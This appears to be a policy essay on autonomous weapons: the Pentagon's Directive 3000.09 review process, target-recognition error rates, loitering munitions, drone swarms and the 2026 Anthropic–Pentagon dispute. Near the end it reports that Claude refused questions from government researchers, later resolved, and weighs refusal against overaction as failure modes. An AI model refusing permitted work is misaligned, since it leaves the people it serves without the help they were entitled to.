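Boulanin and colleagues consider many of the same factors but don't propose a default. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, they and other experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, varying the target profile, sensors, communications and presence of civilians. They concluded that no single combination of controls suits every attack. Whatever the combination, they want users to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and to exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack.

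In their framework, people have to compensate for weakness in one kind of control by strengthening another. A weapon that stays active for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area or tighter control of its surroundings. If an enemy may jam the link to the supervisor, users need limits that work without that link. They also consider the users themselves, which the exposure model leaves out. For example, two crews may fire the same missile into the same water, but only one may understand what the missile's seeker will accept as a target.

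They think supervision seems necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" settings. For weapons that target people, they think it is probably necessary in all circumstances, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. For weapons that target objects, it might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make users certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk. Elsewhere, however, they write that all foreseeable scenarios would need all three kinds of control, including human–machine interaction. They don't explain how this fits with the exception or give an example of a setting that would qualify for it.

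Suppose soldiers have watched a road all evening and then lay an anti-vehicle mine with a four-hour timer. Amoroso and Tamburrini might reject the mine because no human is involved after it is armed, or accept it because it is confined to one spot for a few hours. They don't give a figure for how strict the limits must be. Boulanin and colleagues would want the soldiers to be reasonably certain that no bus will come, and an evening's observation is better evidence of that for the first hour than for the fourth.

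## Who approves these weapons and by what rules

Designers, testers, lawyers, officials and commanders each make part of the decision to use force, and some of them have to do so before they know the setting in which the weapon will be used. For example, soldiers who lay a mine with a four-hour timer can judge the road in front of them, but other people chose the weight that sets off the mine and tested its timer years earlier. Approval of missiles and drones works in much the same way.

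### From design to launch

Suppose an American military service wants a drone that searches a stretch of enemy coast for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds without asking an operator. The service would need approval under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as well as under the department's ordinary rules for buying weapons.

Lawyers review a drone designed to attack radars twice, with a preliminary review before full development begins and a complete one before the drone enters service. They have to consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They could reject a drone that attacked every radio transmitter, since many transmitters are civilian. But they can't determine in advance whether a particular attack would be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the radar at the time.

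Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. On a test range, they can measure how often the seeker accepts the wrong radar as a target, but the rate may be quite different on a coast where they never flew the drone. Safety engineers look for ways the drone could fire by accident or an intruder could take it over.

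The service then writes tactics for the drone and trains its operators. In a war, commanders set rules of engagement that can be much stricter than the original approval, as Britain's were for Brimstone in Afghanistan. Finally, a commander decides whether to launch.

| Stage | What people can judge | What they can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether the weapon has lawful uses, and under what restrictions | Who will be near a particular target |
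| Testing | How often it makes mistakes in the conditions tested | How often it will do so elsewhere |
| Safety certification | The risk of accidental firing or tampering | Whether a deliberate launch is justified |
| Doctrine and training | How crews should normally use it | When the normal method will be wrong |
| Rules of engagement | Which targets and permissions suit the campaign | What is in the area at the time |
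| Decision to use it | The target, its surroundings and the likely harm | What will change after launch |

A commander at the end of this process relies on judgements by people who knew much less about the setting. For example, the designers of the Patriot system that shot down the British Tornado gave it broad criteria for identifying missiles without knowing that it would face Iraq, and nobody narrowed the criteria before the war.

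### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive doesn't define "appropriate" in its main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the term was deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the weapon's environment. The time available, the weapon's function and the ways it might fail also matter. Crews can exercise this judgement before launch, so officials reviewing a weapon have to consider how people will plan its use as well as how they will operate it.

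The directive also has some more concrete requirements. Controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. Clearer controls might have saved the pilot of the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive doesn't set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so the commander decides how wide the limits are. A nine-hour search over a whole province could comply if the commander intended one.

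The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. It only lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. A drone that has lost its link can't get more input from its operator, so it must stop attacking if it can't stay within its time and area limits. Within those limits, the directive doesn't forbid an approved autonomous drone from continuing to attack. A semi-autonomous drone could finish its attack on a target the operator had already selected, but if it then chose another target itself, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

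### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. They consider whether the weapon's method of selecting targets and its planned use together account for the risk to anyone who isn't a target. At the second, they look for evidence that the plans worked. For example, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A system must also be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

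An approval covers only the uses that the officials considered. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved for an empty coast might need another review before anyone used it near a busy port. This rule is sensible because error rates change with the setting, but its effect depends greatly on what people count as a substantial change. If the service asks, a working group of government employees and service members can advise on whether a weapon needs review.

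Weapons in four classes don't need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
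- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The first class covers most fire-and-forget missiles, and the second covers defences such as Phalanx. There is a good reason to exempt those defences, since the attacks they counter leave little time for a decision. But a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 while in automatic mode, so experience doesn't suggest that such weapons are safe enough to need less scrutiny. The exemption removes only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and they must still allow appropriate human judgement. Commanders also need approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its class.

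The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the requirements for testing and legal review, so an urgent weapon should still go through both. But the directive doesn't require the department to tell the public or Congress about a waiver.

### Mines and other exclusions

The directive excludes mines without giving a reason or stating which rules cover them instead. Amended Protocol II and the Pentagon's landmine policy cover mines on land, while customary law and, where it applies, the 1907 Hague convention cover those at sea.

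The directive's exclusion of mines could leave a gap for a weapon like the Captor mine, which released a homing torpedo at submarines. The directive covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which describes the torpedo well. But it doesn't define mines, so it's unclear from the text alone whether a modern Captor would need senior review.

The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones. It therefore wouldn't cover an American missile with only Brimstone's laser mode, but would cover one that could also search for targets by radar. Unarmed drones and systems that aren't weapons are excluded too, so the directive's requirements may not apply to software that only recommends targets to people, however much those people rely on it.

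### The human in the loop

The Pentagon has encouraged the common misreading that the directive requires a human in the loop. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive in June 2026 to support the claim that people had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous functions.

The phrase doesn't appear in the 2023 directive, which sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. That procedure would make little sense if a person had to approve every target. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

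The official's statement might still describe American practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. It argues that a natural reading of the directive is that the military doesn't currently authorize such deployments, but the text establishes only that such a weapon would need senior approval or a waiver.

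### The 2023 revision and Memorandum 11

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding the working group, ethical principles for AI and a flowchart for the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits. Lawfare found it similar to the original in substance, but welcomed its clearer account of which weapons needed extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy hadn't changed radically, and for that reason judged it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

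On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By early December there was no obvious public sign of an update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, in which case the 2023 text is already out of date.

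The memorandum also requires yearly reviews, which CSIS notes give the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual review could help the rules keep up with new technology, but it could also make them easier to loosen. A programme that takes several years might face different rules at its second approval than at its first.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An AI-guided missile without a data link could fail this test if the Pentagon applied it to every attack, but could pass if correcting the software between attacks were enough. The memorandum doesn't state whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

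The current directive, the 2023 version, requires testers to verify that a weapon's AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it using new data. NOTUS is therefore wrong to report that the directive doesn't cover AI or how to test it. However, the requirements are very general. The directive requires the research under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

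### AI that initiates actions

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

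The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they came from a multiyear process. The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so both accounts can be true. But whether the official's assurance is accurate depends on what counts as AI, since Patriot and Aegis have long had automatic modes that can select targets.

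The doctrine doesn't authorize any specific weapon. The 2023 directive requires joint doctrine to comply with its rules, so a new weapon that started attacks under human monitoring would still need senior review unless it fell into an exempt class. The chapter is better evidence of what military planners expect to want than of what they are already allowed to use. If the updated directive changes the review, that could matter much more than the chapter does.

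### Pressure for faster approval

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened approvals for counter-drone weapons in an order of 28 September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the order, lawyers should complete reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The military services can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

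A base with no working defence may lose people to a drone while lawyers consider a weapon, and Hegseth told commanders to weigh that danger alongside the danger of using the weapon. Reusing a review makes sense when nothing important has changed. But the same anti-drone gun can be safe at a desert outpost and dangerous beside an airport, and an official who treats both as the same use will miss that danger. The 10-day legal review matters more because many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision and so don't need senior review.

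The order also gives officials more reason to approve requests to use counter-drone weapons than to refuse them, because anyone who refuses has to send a signed explanation to a central task force. The department said the order didn't change the rules for using the weapons. Hegseth reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

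The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could extend this faster approach to other weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office preparing for the command will try a buying process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing, which might allow a command eager to field a weapon to also run the tests used to judge whether it works.

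The Pentagon's independent testing office would provide some protection because it approves the test plans for major programmes. Under the directive, it approves plans for smaller programmes only if they have been placed under its oversight, and cheap drones may come from small programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary could delegate powers he already has. These plans include no announced change to the directive's senior review.

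### A flexible standard that outsiders can't check

A flexible standard suits the variety of weapons that militaries use. Phalanx would be useless against a fast missile if a person had to approve every shot, but a drone searching a town needs far more human control than a veto. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon wrote the directive to adapt to new technology. He isn't very worried about the coming update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

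Other governments describe the human role differently, but not always more precisely. The Dutch government's "wider loop" counts planning as human control, much as the American standard does. Britain says a person must authorize Phalanx to fire, which seems stricter, but British and American crews could operate the gun in the same way if switching on its automatic mode counts as authorization.

Outsiders can't judge what "appropriate" means in practice without knowing what officials accepted for a particular weapon, and the Pentagon won't tell them. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to disclose which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Yet the Pentagon had described itself as committed to being a "transparent global leader" when it announced the 2023 revision in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09*.

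The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew exactly what a seeker accepted as a target could build decoys or evade it. But it could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected and how often it has granted waivers without revealing how any seeker works. Without even those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are demanding or approve everything.

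The little evidence available from inside AI programmes is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had at least begun to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continue to monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

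Uncertainty about monitoring is a bad sign, because a weapon's approval depends on someone noticing when its surroundings or behaviour change. But the survey doesn't show that the senior review is failing. The 10 projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the principles were guidance, not binding rules.

Congress could check the reviews without making their details public. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels. With this information, legislators could at least compare how the Pentagon interprets the phrase for different weapons.

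## Whether the precedents hold for more capable weapons

Homing weapons have finished attacks unaided for more than 80 years, so supporters of a new drone can usually point to an older weapon that seems to do the same thing. The comparison is only useful if the drone meets the conditions that made the older weapon acceptable. Five conditions recur: people knew which target they were attacking, the weapon responded to a simple trigger that engineers could test, it was live for only a short time, it was confined to a bounded area, and one weapon could do only limited damage if it went wrong.

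A heat-seeking missile fired at a single aircraft comes close to meeting all five conditions. A mine meets fewer, since nobody knows its target in advance and it may stay live for years, but its trigger is simple and it stays where people put it.

Newer weapons depart from these conditions to very different degrees. The table compares a drone that, if its radio link fails, keeps following a target its operator has already marked, a munition that searches for any vehicle of a certain type, and a group of drones that divide targets among themselves.

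| Condition | Drone following a marked target | Munition searching for a type | Drones sharing out targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Yes, one object | No, only a class | Yes, if a person fixes the list |
| Simple, testable trigger | Partly, since software only has to keep hold of one object | No, if it relies on learned recognition | No, and the rules for sharing need testing too |
| Short duration | Usually seconds | Minutes or hours | Until the last drone attacks or lands |
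| Bounded area | Close to the target | The whole search area | Anywhere the drones may go |
| Limited damage | One warhead | One warhead | One warhead each, but many drones can share a mistake |

### A magnetic fuze and a learned recognizer

Engineers can learn fairly completely what sets off a magnetic fuze by driving a car, a bus and a tank past it at various speeds and distances. They may find that a bus sets it off, but they will know that before the mine is laid.

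To build a learned recognizer, engineers collect thousands of images and label what each one contains, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in the software until its answers match the labels. The software then scores each new picture for how closely it resembles, say, a tank, and the weapon attacks if the score is above a threshold. Gubrud (2015), a physicist who wants a ban on most weapons that hunt for targets, describes similar scoring in an anti-ship missile. He points out that designers can't require complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything.

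Good recognition software can distinguish a tank from a bus of the same weight, which a magnetic fuze can't. But the software's designers didn't choose the features it relies on and may not know what they are. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in muddy fields, the software may rely partly on mud to identify a tank.

Testing is much less informative for image-recognition software than for a fuze. Even a small black-and-white picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains over 300,000 brightness values, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. The error rate they measure applies to conditions like the ones they tried. Suppose a recognizer mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets in tested conditions but 30 per cent in untested ones, such as heavy snow. If one encounter in ten happens in untested conditions, the overall error rate is 3.9 per cent,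 and those conditions account for about three-quarters of the mistakes.

Wars keep producing unfamiliar conditions. Since 2024, Russian crews have covered some of their tanks with sheet-metal sheds to protect them from drones. Recognition software trained on bare tanks may miss these. If engineers retrain it to recognize them, it may also become more likely to mistake a barn for a tank. Such software can also give high confidence scores to objects unlike anything in its training data, so a high score does not show that the data included something similar.

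Soldiers who know that a magnetic mine will destroy a bus can avoid laying one on a bus route, but they can't plan around an undiscovered fault in a target recognizer. A recognizer may therefore make fewer mistakes than a fuze on average and still leave a commander less certain about what will happen in a particular attack.

### Following a marked target after the link fails

Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator. CSIS writes that most of them crash or drift off course if jamming, hills or distance cut the link. Terminal guidance is meant to prevent this. The operator marks a vehicle in the live video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, even if the link is lost. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine by 2026.

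If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from a lorry and flying at 25 metres a second, the drone hits 20 seconds later. The lorry may have moved 200 metres by then, but the drone's camera has followed it, so the operator's choice of target hasn't become outdated, as it can with a Harpoon whose radar is off. But the operator can no longer stop the attack if the driver gets out to surrender or a bus pulls alongside. A missile crew without a data link accepts that it can't stop its attack either, often for minutes.

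The software may also lose the lorry behind a building and pick up a similar one on the other side. A drone that crashes or flies home after losing its target attacks only what the operator marked, but if it searches for another lorry, nobody has chosen what it hits. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not, after losing communications, select and attack anything an operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications.

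Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb went a little beyond following a single marked object. Operators picked the target groups on their screens, but Just Security reports that each drone could also identify and prioritize targets after losing its signal. Prioritizing may mean choosing one bomber from a row of them. This was much safer on military airfields than it would be on a road, because the bombers were parked and few other objects there resemble them. Just Security doesn't report how many drones actually finished an attack without a signal.

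There is too little public evidence to calculate a hit rate for this kind of guidance. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but it doesn't explain its method, and the figure measures how much armies use drones, not how often the drones hit. A useful hit rate would require a record of every launch in which the link failed, showing whether the drone hit the marked target, hit something else or missed. Videos of successful strikes can't provide this record because armies choose which ones to publish.

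If the drone can't switch targets by itself, the comparison with a fire-and-forget missile is a good one. The drone is better in some respects, since the operator can see the target seconds before impact. The main weakness is the tracking software, which is harder to test than a fuze but has far less time and space in which to go wrong.

### The V2U and searching for a type of vehicle

A munition that searches for any tank of a given model is closer to the Harpy than to a homing missile, because its operator chooses a type of target and not a particular one. It uses image recognition where the Harpy uses a radar receiver. A tank's model doesn't always show which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so a munition that never mistook anything else for a T-72 would still attack both sides' tanks.

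Civilian vehicles are the greater worry. If the munition flies at 60 kilometres an hour for 40 minutes and its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, it searches 16 square kilometres and, with two civilian vehicles in each, passes about 32. If the recognizer accepts 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets and the munition finds no tank first, the chance that it accepts at least one is 27 per cent. If it accepts 5 per cent, the chance is 80 per cent.

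The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, may be a weapon of this kind. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can reportedly operate where jamming blocks radio control, and use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukraine's intelligence services have a strong interest in understanding the V2U correctly, but they may also benefit from portraying Russia's weapons as out of control.

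CSIS contradicts itself about the V2U. It writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. This may be partly because CSIS sets a higher standard in the first statement, where it describes a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage a target unaided, so the V2U could meet that definition without meeting CSIS's higher standard.

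A camera and a powerful processor in a drone's wreckage would show that it could run recognition software, but not whether its crew had already marked the vehicle it hit. To establish that, investigators would need the settings the crew entered before launch and a record of when the link failed. The evidence of what the V2U can do is therefore much better than the evidence of how Russia uses it. Neither CSIS nor Just Security gives a figure for how often it hits the right object.

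An earlier case from Libya remains unresolved for the same reason. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM, which makes the drone, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The lack of a link doesn't settle the matter, because a drone without one may be pursuing a target that somebody marked earlier or one that it found itself.

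### Groups of drones that share out targets

According to CSIS, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone currently takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides to attack. Manufacturers offer software that would let one person direct many drones. Anduril, for example, describes its Altius drones as working in teams "under the command of a single human operator".

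People can still choose the targets when software divides them among weapons. If a commander selects ten tanks and software assigns a drone to each, it makes little moral or legal difference which drone hits which tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for a salvo of missiles fired at a line of tanks, although they treat swarming in general as a reason for stricter control.

The spare drones are more of a problem. Suppose the commander sends 20 drones against the ten tanks, expecting to lose half, but loses only five. Once ten drones have destroyed the tanks, five are still flying. If they return or crash in an empty field, the drones have attacked only the targets the commander chose. If the software finds them new targets nearby, it has started to select targets.

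A mistake can also spread through the group. If one drone reports a bus as a tank, the software may send two more to make sure of destroying it, so one mistake can do more damage than a single small warhead would. Requiring a second drone to confirm each target would help if it had a different sensor or a better view, but much less if it ran the same recognizer from a similar angle.

Command software, rather than the drones themselves, may select the targets. Modern command software combines reports from many sensors and assigns targets to whatever weapons are available. CSIS argues that any program that can select and engage targets in this way is itself an autonomous weapon, and it wants the American definition to cover such programs. This makes sense, because a drone that flies to the coordinates it receives could pass every test of its own accuracy and still destroy a farmhouse that a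 program elsewhere had labelled a command post. Something similar happened in 2003, when a Patriot missile accurately hit an aircraft that the system's computer had misidentified. CSIS forecasts that such software will soon operate without a person.

### When a selected formation scatters

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security notes that the Pentagon doesn't explain how tightly bound such a group must be. It is therefore unclear whether the tanks in Just Security's example, which scatter in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives, would still count as the selected group.

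Suppose the formation had 12 tanks that could drive at 30 kilometres an hour. If they scattered five minutes before the drones arrived, they could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of where they split up, an area of about 20 square kilometres. If they scattered as soon as the reconnaissance aircraft spotted them, they could be up to 10 kilometres away, and the area would be about 314 square kilometres.

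Other vehicles in the area may look like these tanks. Some may belong to the commander's own side or have crews who are trying to surrender. With one such vehicle per 10 square kilometres, the smaller area would contain two, so about 86 per cent of the vehicles the drones might accept would come from the selected formation. The larger area would contain about 31, and the share would fall to 28 per cent. The recognizer might work perfectly in both cases, since every vehicle it accepted would look like one of the tanks. But the commander selected those tanks because they were together in a particular place, and a tank's appearance does not show whether it was there.

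Most enemy tanks are lawful targets in a war, so hitting one from a different formation may not be a crime. The danger is that the commander judged the surroundings of one formation in one place, and a tank that has since scattered may be hiding between houses. Just Security considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack could be held responsible if the drones then break the law.

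An aircraft watching the formation could follow each tank as it leaves, so that the drones could attack the same tanks the commander selected. It would need enough cameras to follow 12 vehicles in different directions, and trees or smoke may still hide some. The drones could also send back pictures and wait for a new decision, if their link works. Without an aircraft or a working link, the commander could set a limit beforehand, such as attacking only within a kilometre of the last confirmed position. Each of these methods would let some tanks escape. Letting the drones search the whole area for tanks would catch more, but the commander would then have chosen only a class of target and an area, as a Harpy's operator does.

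### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk flew so far that its seeker could easily find the wrong ship when it arrived. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was due to enter service in 2018, addresses this problem with better target recognition. Gubrud describes a promotional video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in which the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach. It does this without contact with a person, though possibly in contact with other missiles.

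In December 2013 Gubrud asked American officials whether the missile was autonomous, but they didn't answer. The Pentagon later confirmed to a New York Times reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from senior review.

Gubrud argues that the semi-autonomous label already covers weapons that choose their targets. The directive lets an operator select a target before the weapon starts looking for it, which allows what Gubrud calls a hunting mission. It doesn't state whether the operator must specify the target by name, type, location or behaviour. When an anti-ship missile arrives, its software has to determine from imperfect data whether a ship is the one the operator meant. Gubrud considers this a decision. If the missile hits the intended ship, he writes, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". He would call any weapon autonomous if it needs no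 further human action.

Scharre and Horowitz prefer to use the word "decision" only for people, and ask whether a person decided to attack the particular ship that the missile attacks. Under their definition, a missile with sophisticated target recognition is still semi-autonomous if it uses that recognition to hit only what a person chose. Gubrud replies that even the Terminator might then count as semi-autonomous, provided a human had nominated its target.

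Gubrud is right that the missile does more than correct its aim, because when several ships are in view its software determines which one it hits. But his definition also counts most missiles that lock on after launch as autonomous. He accepts this and suggests exempting some older weapons from any ban. Scharre and Horowitz's definition separates a missile aimed at one known ship from one sent to find any ship of a class, which seems the more important difference. If the crew has identified a particular cruiser, target recognition keeps the missile from hitting the ferry beside it. But when the crew enters only a type of ship and an area, nobody has selected a particular ship as the target. This definition is much harder for outsiders to apply, however, because they need to know what the crew entered, and a promotional video can't show which use the Navy intends.

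The senior review did little to clarify this in its early years. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the semi-autonomous class was broad enough to include every candidate.

### Better aim, or another landmine

Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided weapons have increased human control over war. Before guided weapons, air forces bombed whole cities, whereas a guided bomb can hit a particular building or even a floor of it. They think weapons that use better recognition to hit targets people have chosen continue more than 70 years of practice, and they expect no substantially new problems from them. They don't extend this conclusion to weapons that search a wide area. They think the risk of such a weapon depends on how far it can travel, whether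 it attacks people or objects, and how destructive it is.

Guided bombs reduced harm by accurately hitting places that people had picked, so their history is good evidence about a drone that follows a marked lorry but weak evidence about a munition that searches for any tank. Better recognition could still make such a munition reduce harm, depending on what it replaces. Replacing a field of anti-vehicle mines with munitions that don't attack buses would probably protect civilians, but using them in place of missiles fired at identified tanks probably wouldn't.

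Other writers treat mines as a warning. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025), an Army colonel, argues that military planners valued mines for their immediate tactical benefits and didn't foresee decades of harm to farmers and other civilians, whose views they hadn't sought. He concludes that autonomous weapons need strict limits on time and place and robust fail-safe mechanisms. He calls mines "fire-and-forget" weapons, which obscures the fact that a mine can be dangerous for decades and a missile in flight only for minutes. A drone with a 40-minute battery can't search for victims for years, although its unexploded warhead can still injure people.

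Bell's comparison with submarines is more worrying for short-lived weapons. Before the First World War, warships were supposed to stop and search merchant ships and ensure their crews' safety before sinking them. Germany abandoned this practice in 1915, and the United States, which had supported restoring it between the wars, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell expects any country with autonomous weapons to face similar pressure to loosen its limits on them when it fights a strong enemy.

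Human Rights Watch made a related argument in 2016 against judging weapons by their safest uses. Supporters of autonomous weapons cite their use against submarines, incoming rockets and isolated targets in deserts. Supporters of cluster munitions had also cited military targets in empty deserts, but armies fired them into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The mines near Shiraz would be another example if, as seems very probable, American aircraft dropped them.

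However, militaries don't always widen their use of a weapon. Britain avoided Brimstone's radar mode in Afghanistan but used it in the Libyan desert, and the US Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk without ever firing it in combat. Limits that are hard to change, such as a drone's small battery, offer more protection against wartime pressure than limits that depend on orders, such as the size of a search box, which a crew can enlarge in a minute.

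### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over how the Pentagon could use much more general software. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model that can analyse reports and draft plans. Such a model is more likely to help choose targets than to steer a drone into one. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

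Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule them out for the future. The Pentagon said it didn't want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. That could include autonomous weapons, because American policy allows them if senior officials approve.

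Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. In court, the government questioned the model's reliability. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that the model had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after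 deployment.

Anthropic worried about AI that attacks when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon worried about AI that fails to act when it should. Both are real failures, and reducing one can increase the other. To protect friendly aircraft from Patriot, the Army required permission to fire, which then came too late to stop a missile. Which failure is worse depends on the task. A ship may sink if a model refuses to fire on an incoming missile, whereas a refusal to summarize a report only delays an analyst.

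The courts have disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth made under two separate laws. On 27 August a federal court in California found the designation invalid under the first law and ruled that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns risks from an "adversary", whereas the second covers risks from "any person". The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It considered whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable and did not assess whether Claude could reliably select targets.

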